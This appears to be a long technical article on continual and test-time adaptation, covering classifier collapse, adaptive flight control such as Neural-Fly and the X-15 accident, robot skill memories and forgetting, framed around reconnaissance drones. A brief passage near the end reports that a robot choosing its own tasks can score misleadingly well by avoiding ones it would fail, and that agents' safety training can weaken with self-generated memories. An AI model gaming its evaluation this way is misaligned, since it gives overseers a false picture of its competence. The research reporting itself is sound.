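A related technique, pseudo-labelling, trains the model on its own most probable answer as if a person had supplied the label. Developers often restrict it to answers above a confidence threshold. In the two-class case, when the most probable answer is "military", the push towards that answer is $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability the model assigns to it. This method therefore also makes the model more confident in the answer it already rated most probable.

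In *Continual Test-Time Domain Adaptation*, Wang, Fink and colleagues (2022) tested adaptation under continually changing conditions. They showed a network small photos in 100 classes, with 15 kinds of damage one after another. On the first kind, pseudo-labelling had a lower error rate than recomputed averages alone (38.1% against 42.1%). By the last kind, its error rate had risen to 64.5% and Tent's was 90.4%, while the network was wrong on 41.2% of photos both with recomputed averages and with no adaptation.

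The team's own method, CoTTA, slows the spread of mistakes in three ways. It keeps two copies of the network, a student that learns quickly and a teacher that supplies the labels. After each step, the teacher's parameters $\theta'$ move slightly towards the student's parameters $\theta$:

$$\theta' \leftarrow \alpha\,\theta' + (1-\alpha)\,\theta$$

If $\alpha$ is 0.999, a bad batch moves the teacher only a thousandth of the way toward the student. When the original network has low confidence in its prediction for an image, the method averages the teacher's predictions over several altered copies, such as blurred or recoloured ones. Finally, the method restores a small random share of the student's parameters to their original values at every step. At the 1% rate used in this test, a given parameter has a 63% chance of being restored at least once within 100 steps. CoTTA's error on the last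 kind of damage was 33.5%.

The team also tested on real driving scenes, where a network trained in clear weather labelled every pixel as road, car, person and so on. The scenes went from fog to night, rain and snow, and the sequence ran ten times. Tent's score on snow fell from 57.3 in the first round to 47.8 in the tenth, well below the unadapted network's 57.8. CoTTA stayed at 59.7. Across all conditions, CoTTA beat the unadapted network by only 1.9 points. Recomputing the averages gave worse results than no adaptation, because this newer type of network has just one batch normalisation layer. The ten rounds total 16,000 images, which a drone's camera records in under 11 minutes at 25 frames a second.

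Later designs keep the teacher but change what it learns from. The survey *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision* (2026) describes one design that filters out unreliable images before they reach the teacher and another that prevents one class's cluster of images from spreading into neighbouring classes.

### Why a patrol is a hard case

Most early tests used large, shuffled batches with a single kind of image corruption. But a patrolling drone may process one frame at a time, see only trucks for several minutes, and fly in and out of fog. *Towards Stable Test-Time Adaptation in Dynamic Wild World* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2023) tested these conditions on ImageNet-C at its highest severity. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for a ResNet-50 with batch normalisation and for a vision transformer, which computes its averages within each image. SAR is the team's method.

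| Stream of images | ResNet-50, unadapted | ResNet-50, Tent | Transformer, unadapted | Transformer, Tent | Transformer, SAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorted by class | 18.0 | 2.1 | 29.9 | 47.3 | 58.0 |
| One image at a time | 18.0 | 0.1 | 29.9 | 47.7 | 56.3 |
| 15 kinds of damage mixed | 18.0 | 2.3 | 29.9 | 16.5 | 57.1 |

With 1,000 classes, random guessing would be right 0.1% of the time. Batch normalisation is much of the problem, because its averages depend on whatever images are in the batch. Attackers can exploit this too. *Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation* (Wu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) showed that malicious images in a batch can change the answers for harmless ones. The transformer avoids this dependence and often gains a lot from Tent, but its average result hides some bad failures. When the images came sorted by class, Tent cut the transformer's accuracy on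 snow from 15.8% to 7.7% and on frost from 26.3% to 12.0%.

Severity matters too. With the same mixture at a moderate level of damage, Tent slightly improved the ResNet-50, from 39.7% to 41.1%.

Niu and colleagues examined a failing network and found that it had begun to put every image in the same class, as in the example with the van. The updates suddenly became very large just before this collapse, then shrank almost to zero. The formula for two classes shows why, since $p(1-p)$ approaches zero as the model becomes certain. Because a collapsed model is highly confident, its updates do almost nothing to move it back towards its earlier state.

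SAR skips images with high entropy, which tend to cause large, erratic updates. It also looks for parameters at which small changes hardly affect the entropy, so one bad update does less damage. As a last resort, it restores the original parameters when average entropy becomes suspiciously low. On class-sorted snow images, the transformer's accuracy was 19.7% with the first two measures and 49.1% with all three. A long, clear view of one convoy could also produce low entropy and trigger an unnecessary reset, though this would undo only the adaptation gained so far. *Adapt in the Wild* (2025), a follow-up to SAR, adds a penalty meant to stop the internal features from collapsing as well.

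### Turning it off and on again

If restoring the original parameters is the most useful part of a complicated method, doing only that may be enough. *RDumb* (Press, Schneider and colleagues, 2023) tested this on streams of 7.5 million images in which the damage gradually changed from one kind to another. Its method lowers entropy in the usual way, ignores uncertain and repetitive images, and returns to the original parameters every 1,000 steps. All figures are percentages of correct answers for a ResNet-50, and two of the five tests in the last column use shorter streams.

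| Method | What limits the drift | Long stream, medium difficulty | Average of five tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | Nothing changes | 17.3 | 20.5 |
| Recomputed averages | New averages for every batch | 27.9 | 28.9 |
| Tent | Nothing | 1.4 | 9.2 |
| CoTTA | Slow teacher, random restoration | 7.7 | 19.1 |
| EATA | Penalty for leaving the original parameters | 35.4 | 35.5 |
| RDumb | Full reset every 1,000 steps | 38.9 | 37.9 |

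Every earlier method that trained on its own predictions, except EATA, eventually did worse than no adaptation. This included CoTTA, which had given steady results on driving scenes but not on these much longer streams. With a vision transformer, EATA also did worse than no adaptation, scoring 38.5% against 42.0%, while RDumb reached 50.2%. The resets were essential, since nearly the same training rule without resets or EATA's penalty scored 1.1% on the medium stream. Recomputing the averages for each batch never led to collapse, because errors from one batch don't carry over to the next.

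At 25 frames a second, 7.5 million images would take more than 80 hours to record. A small drone never flies that long, so the worst of these results matter mainly for systems that operate for days or carry their adapted parameters from one flight to the next. RDumb resets the model every 1,000 steps of 64 images each, or about every 43 minutes of video. Loading the tested model before every take-off might therefore give a small drone much of the same protection.

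The right interval varies, however. *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) points out that accuracy drops sharply just after each reset, which could come at a bad moment for an operator. It describes an alternative that performs about as well and has no interval to tune. Mishra (2026), in *RDumb++*, resets only when the model's predictions show signs of drift. Over nine streams of a million images each, this was 2 to 3 points more accurate than resetting on a fixed schedule. An earlier method, from *Persistent Test-time Adaptation in Recurring Testing Scenarios* (2023), beat RDumb at every reset frequency its developers tried. Fixed resets are no longer the best available method, but they remain a strong baseline.

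Someone also has to choose the settings. *If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning* (2021) found that results depend heavily on the size and number of training steps, and that simple methods with good settings can match elaborate ones. Researchers often choose these settings using test labels that an operator would not have. In *Realistic Evaluation of Test-Time Adaptation Algorithms*, Cygert, Sójka and Trzciński (2024) compared methods without relying on those labels. The only method that worked reliably however they chose its settings was one that resets after every step. The selection procedures that worked consistently needed either the pretraining data or a few labelled images from the new conditions. The drone operators' 20 snow images might be more useful for ruling out bad settings than for training.

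The ranking of methods changes again when speed is taken into account. Research tests usually let a method finish processing one image before giving it the next, but a camera keeps producing images in the meantime. *Revisiting Test Time Adaptation under Online Evaluation* fed images to each method at a constant rate, so slow methods had fewer chances to adapt. In this test, SHOT, a simpler method from 2020, did better than SAR.

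### Newer models

Much of the research in 2025 and 2026 concerns models that connect images with text, such as CLIP, which classifies a picture by comparing it with written class names. *The Illusion of Progress?* (Sheng, Liang and colleagues, 2025) compared 15 ways of adapting them. On ten specialised collections, including flowers, aircraft and satellite images, CLIP averaged 55.8% accuracy. The first method of this kind, which adjusts the text given to the model, raised this to 57.8%, and the best later one to 59.4%. Most methods made SigLIP, a newer model, slightly worse on the same collections. They also combined poorly with earlier fine-tuning, a drawback for an army that has already tuned its model on military images. Methods that improved accuracy often made the confidence scores less trustworthy.

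In *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested more than 20 methods and grouped them by what they change. Some update the model's parameters. Others keep the parameters fixed and store information from earlier images, such as typical features for each class. A third group does neither and only combines several views of the current image. The table shows the best average accuracy in each group.

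| Kind of shift | Unadapted | Updates parameters | Stores a memory | Changes nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural variations, such as sketches and hard photos | 57.2 | 63.0 | 62.5 | 60.9 |
| Specialised classes | 63.8 | 66.1 | 69.4 | 64.9 |
| Artificial noise, blur and weather | 25.5 | 35.0 | 29.8 | 27.1 |

No single method scored best on every test. The method that scored highest on artificial damage adjusts normalisation layers, but it gained less than a point on natural variations. Methods that keep the model fixed and add a memory can also fail, and one fell to 3.9% on damaged images. With these methods, however, deleting the memory restores exactly the model that was tested.

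These models can still collapse. When Huang and colleagues let one text-adjusting method run without resets, accuracy fell below 10% within 2,000 images, or 80 seconds of video, and ended at around 3%. The methods that update parameters took at least 0.2 seconds per image, and most of the others took 0.10 to 0.15 seconds. A new frame arrives every 0.04 seconds, so a drone would have to skip most frames even if it carried the hardware the researchers used.

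Long runs of one class did not destroy CLIP's accuracy in the same way, probably because the written class names stay fixed. Most methods gained little from such streams. Two that analyse a whole batch together did much better, and the better of them reached 71.0% when the classes came one after another. The number of classes in the batch can still matter. *Realistic Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* (2025), which introduced one of these two methods, reports that it raised CLIP's average accuracy from 58.7% to 64.1% with a moderate number of classes, but only to 61.8% with a very high number. In the second case, accuracy on aircraft types fell from 17.0% to 14.8%.

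### Drones and object detection

Several drone researchers avoid changing a network's parameters in flight. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) note in *AdaptFly* that small drones lack the computing power for such updates. Their system, which labels the pixels of aerial images, adjusts a small extra input to the network when it detects unusual values in its internal signals. Drones can share useful adjustments by radio using very little data. The system did better than both fixed models and earlier adaptation methods, including on real flights in varied weather. *UAV-OVO* (2026), which recognises human actions from new camera angles, also keeps every parameter fixed and shifts the features instead, because updates during live video can be computationally demanding or unstable.

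Work on detecting and tracking objects is less mature. *Test-Time Adaptive Object Detection with Foundation Model* (2025) proposes a method for detection, and *Test-Time Selective Adaptation for Cross-Modal UAV Object Tracking with Token Shift* (2026) proposes one for tracking from drones. *Teaching in adverse scenes* (2025), which adapts drone detectors to fog and haze before they are used, describes research on aerial images in bad conditions as "still in its infancy".

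Results from classification may well be too optimistic for a detector. Images given to a classifier always contain an object to classify, but most of what a detector examines is background, so it must also determine whether each region contains a vehicle. A low score for a camouflaged tank amounts to classifying it as background, and training that raises confidence will lower that score further.

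## Why does real-time adaptation work better for controlling motion than for recognising targets?

A detector that adapts in flight has no correct answers to learn from, but a flight controller can measure its own errors. If a gust pushes a reconnaissance drone 20 centimetres off its path, the controller can change a setting and measure almost immediately whether the error has shrunk.

A motion controller also has far less to learn than a target detector. *Neural-Fly Enables Rapid Learning for Agile Flight in Strong Winds* (O'Connell, Shi and colleagues, 2022) describes a drone controller that adjusts only 12 numbers in flight, updating them 50 times a second. In one minute it receives 3,000 sets of measurements, though consecutive ones are much alike. If the drone's operators managed to confirm or reject 20 vehicle reports in that minute, the detector would get 20 yes-or-no answers with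 which to correct what may be millions of parameters, and none about the vehicles it had missed. Each answer is also less useful than a measured position error, because "twenty centimetres too far left" gives the size and direction of the correction needed, while "not a tank" does not identify the vehicle.

### A controller that estimates the wind

Suppose the drone should fly along a straight line at a constant speed, and a steady tailwind adds an unknown acceleration $a$. Let $e$ be its actual speed minus its intended speed. An adaptive controller commands the acceleration

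$$u = -ke - \hat{a}$$

The first part is ordinary feedback, which pushes back in proportion to the error. The second cancels the wind, using the controller's current estimate $\hat{a}$. With feedback alone, the drone would settle at the speed where the push-back balances the wind. If $a$ is 2 m/s² and $k$ is 2 per second, it would fly 1 m/s too fast for as long as the wind blew. The adaptive controller removes this error by changing its estimate:

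$$\frac{d\hat{a}}{dt} = \gamma e$$

While the drone flies too fast, the estimate rises and the controller pushes back harder. The number $\gamma$ sets how quickly the estimate rises. If $\gamma$ is 1 and the estimate starts at zero, the speed error peaks at 0.74 m/s after one second and falls below 0.1 m/s within five. By then the estimate has reached 1.9 m/s².

Many ordinary controllers can also cancel a constant push by adding up past errors. Adaptive control is more useful when the disturbance depends on how the vehicle moves, as air resistance does. Engineers write such a disturbance as $Y(x)\,a$, where $Y(x)$ is a known function of the vehicle's motion, called a feature, and $a$ is an unknown coefficient. The controller cancels $Y(x)\,\hat{a}$, where $\hat{a}$ is its estimate of $a$, and changes that estimate at the rate $\gamma\,Y(x)\,e$. *Meta-Learning for Adaptive Control with Automated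 Mirror Descent* (Tang, Sun and Azizan, 2024) gives the general form for vehicles with many features and directions of movement.

The proof that this works combines the speed error and the estimation error in one number:

$$V = \tfrac{1}{2}e^2 + \tfrac{1}{2\gamma}(\hat{a}-a)^2$$

When the two rules above determine how $e$ and $\hat{a}$ change, the terms containing the unknown $a$ cancel, which leaves

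$$\frac{dV}{dt} = -ke^2$$

$V$ therefore never rises, and it falls whenever there is a speed error. Since it can't fall below zero, the speed error must shrink to zero. The true value $a$ appears in the proof but not in the controller, so nobody needs to know it.

### What the proof assumes

The disturbance must have the form the engineers wrote down. If air resistance grows with the square of the speed but the controller's only feature is the speed itself, part of the force remains unmodelled. Tang and colleagues prove that if this unmodelled force is bounded, the tracking error still shrinks to within a limit, though not to zero. The limit is proportional to the unmodelled force and gets smaller as the feedback gets stronger. The proof gives no limit on the error unless someone can bound the unmodelled force.

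The vehicle must also be able to produce the force that cancels the disturbance. A drone whose motors are already at full power can't push any harder, however accurately it estimates the disturbance. Tang and colleagues assume a vehicle that can push in any direction immediately, whereas an ordinary four-propeller drone has to tilt before it can move sideways.

Good tracking doesn't prove that the estimates are right. Suppose the air's push has a constant part of 1 m/s² and a part that grows by 0.2 m/s² for every metre per second of speed. At 5 m/s the total is 2 m/s², so a controller that treats the whole push as constant tracks perfectly at that speed. When the drone speeds up to 10 m/s, the push grows to 3 m/s², but the controller still cancels only 2 m/s² until it uses the new tracking errors to correct its estimate. To separate the two parts, the drone has to vary its speed, which control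 engineers call excitation. Many stability proofs require enough excitation at all times, but as O'Connell and colleagues point out, deliberately disturbing the flight path makes tracking worse.

### Neural-Fly: features learned beforehand, coefficients in flight

Air flowing around four propellers in a crosswind is too complicated for engineers to write down good features by hand, so Neural-Fly, the controller that O'Connell and colleagues built at the California Institute of Technology, learns them from flight data. It assumes that the same features can describe the air's effect in every wind, and that only their mixture changes from one wind to another.

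The team first flew a 2.6-kilogram drone along random paths for two minutes in each of six steady winds, from still air to 6.1 m/s. For each of the 36,000 recorded moments, software calculated the force that the drone's known physics could not explain. These forces served as the labels, so 12 minutes of flying produced a complete training set without any human labelling.

The team then trained a network $\phi$ to turn the drone's speed, tilt and motor commands into features, such that

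$$\text{unexplained force} \approx \phi(x)\,a$$

with one network for all winds and a separate set of coefficients $a$ for each. In each round of training, software picked a wind, calculated the best coefficients from one batch of data, and adjusted the network so that they also predicted the forces in another batch. Like the few-shot method MAML, this prepares a model to be adapted. The team also used domain-adversarial training, so that the features would not reveal which wind was blowing. Drones lean into the wind, and the network might otherwise have memorised which lean went with which wind. Training took five minutes on a desktop computer.

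In flight the network stays fixed, and the controller changes only the coefficients:

$$\frac{d\hat{a}}{dt} = -\lambda\hat{a} \;-\; P\phi^{\top}R^{-1}(\phi\hat{a}-y) \;+\; P\phi^{\top}s$$

The last term uses the tracking error $s$, as in the simple example. The middle term uses the difference between the predicted force $\phi\hat{a}$ and the measured force $y$, so the controller can correct its estimate of the wind before the drone has drifted far. The first term pulls the coefficients gently towards zero, which removes the need for constant excitation. $P$ and $R$ set the size of the corrections, and $P$ adjusts itself during the flight. These calculations take about 10 milliseconds on a computer the size of a credit card.

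The table shows how far, in centimetres, the drone strayed on average from a figure-eight path 2.5 metres wide. INDI and L1 are established methods that estimate the whole disturbing force directly, without features. Neural-Fly's training data contained no wind above 6.1 m/s.

| Controller | Still air | 4.2 m/s | 8.5 m/s | 12.1 m/s | Varying, 6.1–10.9 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary feedback | 10.8 | 9.9 | 14.7 | 21.6 | 28.2 |
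| L1 | 4.2 | 5.2 | 11.1 | 21.3 | 11.6 |
| INDI | 6.3 | 5.9 | 8.2 | 10.1 | 10.3 |
| Neural-Fly without learned features | 5.0 | 5.7 | 6.9 | 11.2 | 12.1 |
| Neural-Fly with features from another drone | 3.4 | 4.4 | 5.9 | 9.4 | 8.0 |
| Neural-Fly | 2.9 | 3.7 | 5.3 | 8.7 | 6.9 |

Neural-Fly had the lowest error in every wind, but in the strongest it beat INDI by only 1.4 centimetres. L1, also an adaptive controller, did hardly better than ordinary feedback at 12.1 m/s. Features learned on a drone weighing about half as much worked almost as well as features learned on the drone itself, which should make it easier to equip a mixed fleet. At twice the highest wind speed in training, Neural-Fly's error was three times its value in still air. This was a much smaller loss of performance than the US Air Force's missile classifier showed when its sensor changed.

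These results depended on precise measurements. In the wind tunnel, 12 infrared cameras located the drone to within about a centimetre. Outdoors, in winds of up to 4.9 m/s, the average error with satellite navigation was 7.5 centimetres, about twice the indoor figure for a similar wind. Gusts may explain some of the difference. A drone whose satellite navigation was jammed would have even poorer feedback to learn from.

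O'Connell and colleagues also prove that the drone's distance from its path eventually stays below

$$\sup_t\left[\,C_1\|d\| + C_2\|\epsilon\| + C_3\left(\lambda\|a\| + \|\dot{a}\|\right)\right]$$

Here $d$ is the force that the features can't represent even with the best coefficients, $\epsilon$ is the measurement noise, and $\dot{a}$ is the rate at which the best coefficients change, which is high in gusty wind. The three $C$s are constants. Nobody knows $d$ before the vehicle reaches the new conditions, and the ceiling on a classifier's target error contains a similar unknown. But the drone measures the actual force as it flies, and a persistent gap between the measured and predicted forces shows that the features fit badly, whereas a classifier's shared error can't be detected from unlabelled images.

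According to O'Connell and colleagues, on-board computers can't adapt the whole network in flight as fast as a flight controller has to run, and the changed network could produce unpredictable commands that make the drone unstable.

Tang and colleagues, at MIT, kept the same division between learned features and a few adjustable coefficients, but also let training choose the rule for updating the coefficients. The standard rule penalises a change of a given size equally in every coefficient. Theirs sets the penalty with an exponent $p$, where $p = 2$ gives the standard rule, and training chose 2.2. In simulated winds, this cut the tracking error by 44% at 2 m/s and by 74% at 10 m/s, compared with the team's earlier method. The training data covered winds only up to 6 m/s, so the advantage was largest in unfamiliar winds. Zewe (2025), in *AI-enabled control system helps autonomous drones stay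 on target in uncertain environments*, gives the example of a drone that carries water to a wildfire through swirling winds. The published test was only a simulation of a simplified drone moving in two dimensions, so it is weaker evidence than Neural-Fly's flights.

### Retraining the whole policy within seconds

Other researchers have let a neural network control the movement itself. Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021) did this for a four-legged robot in *RMA*, short for rapid motor adaptation. Entirely in simulation, they trained a base policy to move the legs and an adaptation module to estimate the current conditions so that the policy could adjust to them. The robot then walked over sand, pebbles, stairs and slippery ground without further training.

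The networks in such systems don't change in use. Pan, Xing and colleagues (2025) argue in *Learning on the Fly* that these networks therefore struggle in conditions outside the range of their simulations. The researchers' method, developed at the University of Zurich, retrains a drone's policy in flight. It starts with a policy trained for about 15 seconds in a very simple simulation. Software records the drone's last few seconds of motion. Every three seconds, small networks learn the difference between the measured and simulated acceleration, and the software adds this difference to the simulation as a correction. Every five seconds, the policy trains in the corrected simulation and the drone receives the new version.

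The training is fast because the simulation is differentiable, meaning software can calculate how a small change in each of the policy's parameters would affect the simulated flight. Ordinary reinforcement learning has to learn this through much trial and error. The policy practises only in simulation, which avoids risky experiments in the air.

The team tested hovering in a realistic flight simulator, with a constant push along all three axes at once. The table gives the final distance from the target in centimetres. DATT is a policy trained for about two hours in varied simulated conditions, including the small push but not the large one.

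| Method | No push | Small push | Large push |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy, no adaptation | 12.8 | 32.8 | 122.8 |
| L1 adaptive control with planning | 9.1 | 13.4 | 55.2 |
| DATT | 1.3 | 0.9 | 23.1 |
| Zurich method, using position and speed | 1.5 | 0.8 | 10.5 |
| Zurich method, using visual features | 8.2 | 9.9 | 20.7 |

In familiar conditions, DATT performed about as well as the Zurich method and flew a circle more accurately. Under the large push, it crashed on both paths the team tested. Training for varied conditions in advance may be enough if developers can predict the range of conditions, but relearning in flight is more valuable when they can't.

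The last two rows of the table support the argument from feedback. The drone was trying to hover in both, but in the last row it received only the image positions of seven points instead of its own position and speed. With only the image positions, its error was about twice as large under the large push and five times as large with no push. Pan and colleagues also found that adaptation from visual features was less stable.

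They repeated the hovering test with a real drone, after increasing its weight from 190 to 260 grams and pointing a fan at it. The drone adapted within two or three updates, or 10 to 15 seconds. However, the learning ran on a workstation with a powerful graphics card, and motion-capture cameras tracked the drone. A small reconnaissance drone could carry neither, and a radio link to a ground computer could be jammed.

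### The X-15 accident

Fast feedback doesn't make adaptation safe. The X-15 was a rocket plane that made nearly 200 research flights between 1959 and 1968, some to the edge of space. Its tail surfaces turned it sharply in dense air but had almost no effect at the top of its climb. One of the three aircraft carried an adaptive controller, the MH-96, to cope with this change.

The pilot's stick set how fast the aircraft should rotate. The controller multiplied the difference between this rate and the measured one by a gain, like $k$ in the drone example, and moved the tail accordingly. A higher gain makes an aircraft follow commands more closely, but above a critical value each correction overshoots and the aircraft oscillates. NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) explains that the MH-96 raised the gain until it detected an oscillation starting, then held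 it there. The designers therefore didn't need accurate aerodynamic data in advance.

The X-15's adaptive control system worked well on most of its 65 flights. Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky report in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program* that pilots generally rated the aircraft at least as highly as the two X-15s with fixed gains, especially during re-entry. But NASA found that pilots' commands could cause the controller to cut the gain at a bad moment. At other times the gain went too high and the aircraft's swings grew. The adaptive gain also compensated for broken electronic parts, which kept the aircraft flying but was partly why pilots generally failed to notice the faults.

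On 15 November 1967, an electrical disturbance degraded the controls of Major Michael Adams's X-15 as it climbed through 85,000 feet. The aircraft began to drift off its heading. It pointed 15 degrees to the right at its peak of 266,000 feet, then kept drifting until it was descending at right angles to its flight path. The MH-96 normally controlled how fast the aircraft rotated, and held a heading only if the pilot selected that function, so a slow drift could build up without strong resistance. The aircraft went into a spin at five times the speed of sound. Adams recovered from the spin at 118,000 feet but was now diving upside down. The MH-96 then began to oscillate, which prevented any further recovery. The X-15 broke up at about 65,000 feet, and Adams died.

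The controller's oscillation removed the last chance of recovery but did not start the accident. NASA's *50 Years Later, the X-15 Is Still a Platform for Knowledge* traces the first fault to an electrical anomaly in an onboard experiment and describes the adaptive system as a contributing factor. Orr, Statler and Barshi (2014), in *The X-15 3-65 Accident*, found that failures in electrical power, flight control and instruments also affected the pilot's decisions, and that the design of the cockpit displays and controls played a part.

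Dydek and colleagues simulated the flight with a reconstruction of the MH-96. They represented the electrical disturbance as an 80% loss of effectiveness in one tail surface, which reproduced the drift, spin and oscillation but not the recovery from the spin. A modern adaptive controller, which measured more of the aircraft's motion and accounted for the limits of the tail surfaces, completed the manoeuvre in the same simulation. The team concluded that every X-15 flight would have ended safely with such a controller. The simulation cannot prove this, because they chose the failure themselves, designed the new controller to handle that type of failure, and did not simulate a human pilot misled by faulty instruments.

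### Robots that store their successes

Robot skills such as picking up a bag fall between steering and recognition. A robot has no continuous measure of how well a grasp will turn out, but its sensors can often confirm afterwards that it is holding something. In *Continual Field-Adaptive Models (CFAMs) for Post-Deployment Physical AI*, Singh, Pancholi and colleagues (2026) use such checks to let a robot learn after deployment without retraining any network.

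A person demonstrates each task once. The software divides the demonstration into skills and stores each as a "capsule", which contains the movement, the position of the objects involved and a code for the situation. In a similar situation, the robot retrieves the nearest capsule and shifts or rotates the stored movement to fit the new scene. If the situation is near the edge of what the capsule covers, the underlying model's confidence is low, and the sensors still confirm success, the robot stores the adjusted movement as a new capsule that it can start from next time. Unused capsules fade, and the software merges near-duplicates to save memory.

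The team tested the system on a robot arm, a four-legged robot, a humanoid, a drone and an off-road vehicle. After the robots had worked through a series of altered scenes, the average success rate of individual skills rose from 74.0% to 87.9%. But success at whole tasks, which matters more to a commander, rose by only 1.8 to 2.4 percentage points on the same five platforms. If a task needed two independent skills, the skill rates would imply a rise in task success from 55% to 77%. Singh and colleagues warn against multiplying the rates because the measurements use different units, but the small gain in completed tasks is still hard to explain.

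The evidence on forgetting is clearer, though it comes only from simulation. The researchers took a robot through five environments in turn and re-tested it on the earlier ones after each. The average change in success on earlier environments, known as backward transfer, was −0.5 points with capsules and −11.4 with LoRA, which updates shared additions to the network. LoRA gained more in the first environment (16.8 points, against 14.2 for capsules), but less by the fifth (7.8 against 12.4). Adding a capsule leaves the network and the existing capsules unchanged, so it should cause little forgetting, at least until the memory fills up and the software has to merge or delete more capsules.

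Six of the ten authors work for Skylark Labs, which builds the system, and the robot tests used the company's own data. The researchers have not measured how often the robot stores a failure as a success, and they acknowledge that a wrong capsule could persist and be reused. The system can only extend skills it already has, so wholly new situations are outside its scope.

The successes a robot stores in the field improve its movements, but not its ability to recognise things. The checks that decide what counts as a success use quantities such as contact, force and stability. A robot sent to collect a suspected bomb could grip the wrong bag firmly, pass every check, and store the movement as a success.

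## What can go wrong when a system keeps learning in use?

If a robot grips the wrong bag and records the grip as a success, it will start from that grip next time. Such errors can arise without enemy interference whenever a system learns from its own experience, and some don't show up in the tests people are most likely to run.

### Losing old skills

Catastrophic forgetting happens because old and new tasks share parameters, while the loss on the new data doesn't measure performance on the old task. Suppose a model has only two parameters, $a$ and $b$, and handles summer images correctly whenever $a + b = 2$ and snow images correctly whenever $a = 3$. After summer training, both parameters are 1. Training on snow alone then raises $a$ to 3 but leaves $b$ at 1, because $b$ has no effect on the snow loss. The sum is now 4, so the model fails on summer images, even though setting $a$ to 3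 and $b$ to −1 would have worked for both seasons.

Replay mixes some stored summer images into the new training. Those images raise the loss whenever $a + b$ moves away from 2, so training lowers $b$ to −1. A large network has millions of parameters, so there is often a setting that suits both tasks.

With freezing, developers keep $a$ and $b$ at 1 and add a third parameter, $c$, that the model uses only in snow, where the condition becomes $a + c = 3$. Setting $c$ to 2 makes the model work in snow, and its summer behaviour can't change while $c$ is switched off. But when to switch $c$ on is hard to judge over half-melted snow.

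In *Can Vision-Language-Action Models Learn from Real-World Data Continually without Forgetting?*, Zhu, Hong and colleagues (2026) measured forgetting on real robot arms. They used a pretrained vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. People first demonstrated ten tasks, including stacking objects and folding clothes, 300 to 500 times each. Five of the tasks used one arm and five used two. The scores below run from 0 to 100, with credit for partly finished tasks.

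| How the model learned five tasks | One arm | Two arms |
|---|---|---|
| A separate model for each task | 86.9 | 88.0 |
| All five at once | 82.6 | 83.2 |
| One after another, new data only | 31.4 | 38.3 |
| One after another, with replay | 97.2 | 97.2 |

After learning the one-arm tasks one after another, without replaying data from earlier tasks, the model scored 20 on the first and 0 on the second, while separate models scored 100 and 97.5. On the fifth it scored 85, the same as a separate model, so a team that tested only the newest skill would have missed the drop on the first two.

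Storing 2% of the old demonstrations, or about ten for each one-arm task, was enough to stop the forgetting on average. With 0.2%, scores on earlier tasks fell by about 9 points. Using the stored examples too rarely in training also caused forgetting. When they made up only 5% of the training batches, scores on earlier tasks fell by 21 points.

*Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) reports similar results for simulated robots. Two large pretrained models forgot almost nothing when 20% of the old data was kept for replay. With 2%, their success rates fell by roughly 10 to 20 percentage points, compared with 40 to 50 for small models trained from scratch. Without replay, even the large models lost 56 to 76 points, and a penalty on changing important parameters hardly helped. A few more training steps could quickly restore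 the lost skills, which means much of the underlying knowledge had survived. Zhu and colleagues suspect that simulations understate the problem, because models may have seen the standard test tasks during pretraining.

Freezing most of a network reduces forgetting but doesn't always eliminate it. *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* (Nguyen, Raha and colleagues, 2026), a review of robots that improve after deployment, describes a system that keeps its main network fixed and learns each skill as a small addition, built to overlap as little as possible with earlier ones. Over 18 skills, the system still showed 16.0% forgetting, compared with 20.8% for the best competing method of the same type, and it succeeded only 52.0% of the time.

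They also argue that a robot has to forget some things, such as the calibration of a part it no longer has. Replay can prevent this forgetting. If covered cargo trucks now hide rocket launchers, every stored image of a covered truck labelled "transport" trains the detector to give the wrong answer, so someone has to correct the stored data before the drone trains on it.

### When a system picks its own examples

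A deployed system's decisions affect what data it collects. If it then learns from that data, an early mistake can prevent its own correction.

Suppose a drone can patrol either of two roads, and each has an enemy vehicle on it half the time. The drone flies each road twice, then always takes the road where it has found a vehicle on a higher share of its flights. There is a 3 in 8 chance that one road yields nothing in its two flights while the other yields at least one vehicle. The drone then never returns to the road that looked empty, because the other road's share can't fall to zero. Further flights correct an estimate that is too high, but an estimate that is too low can last forever because the drone stops flying that road.

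Recognition models can get into the same loop, as the Navy's mine-hunting model would if it trained only on images it had selected itself.

Some robots generate their own training data. Nguyen and colleagues describe a system for robot hands that starts from one human demonstration. Each version of its policy produces movements that help train the next. This process produced more than 2,000 demonstrations, and the final policies succeeded 81.9% of the time in settings held out from training. Such a loop can therefore be productive, but testing in held-out settings matters because, as Nguyen and colleagues warn, a robot with some control over which tasks it attempts can score misleadingly well by avoiding those it would fail. They also cite evidence that software agents' safety training can weaken as the agents accumulate self-generated memories, even when the underlying model is strong.

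The usual remedy is to make some choices at random. If the drone picks its road at random on one flight in ten, it will eventually find that the neglected road is just as busy. Developers can also record how likely the system was to collect each image and weight the image accordingly, so that one with a 10% chance of collection counts ten times in training. But the random flights may miss known targets, and a mislabelled image that counts ten times distorts training ten times as much.

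### Learning by making mistakes

In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions, receives a reward for good results and becomes more likely to repeat the rewarded actions. It may have to take an action to find out that the action is bad, so a drone might crash by trying a turn too steep for its damaged propeller.

Training beforehand helps little with events that developers did not foresee. *Resilient Radio Access Networks* (Matthiesen, Dekorsy and Popovski, 2025) explains that training minimises an average loss, to which an event with probability $\varepsilon$ and loss $L$ contributes only $\varepsilon L$. A failure with a loss of 100 that occurs once in a million training situations adds 0.0001, so even a tiny improvement in routine flying outweighs it. An event that nobody imagined is not in the training data. When one happens, the system has to experiment to learn what its actions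 now lead to, and the paper points out that such experiments inevitably include mistakes, some of them irreversible. The paper is about mobile-phone networks, where trying out an unreliable setting might drop a connection during disaster relief, but its argument doesn't depend on radio.

Making the mistakes in simulation can reduce the danger. Nguyen and colleagues describe a humanoid robot that scans new terrain, rebuilds it in a simulator and retrains there, all in under ten minutes. This avoids most falls, provided the simulated ground behaves like the real ground.

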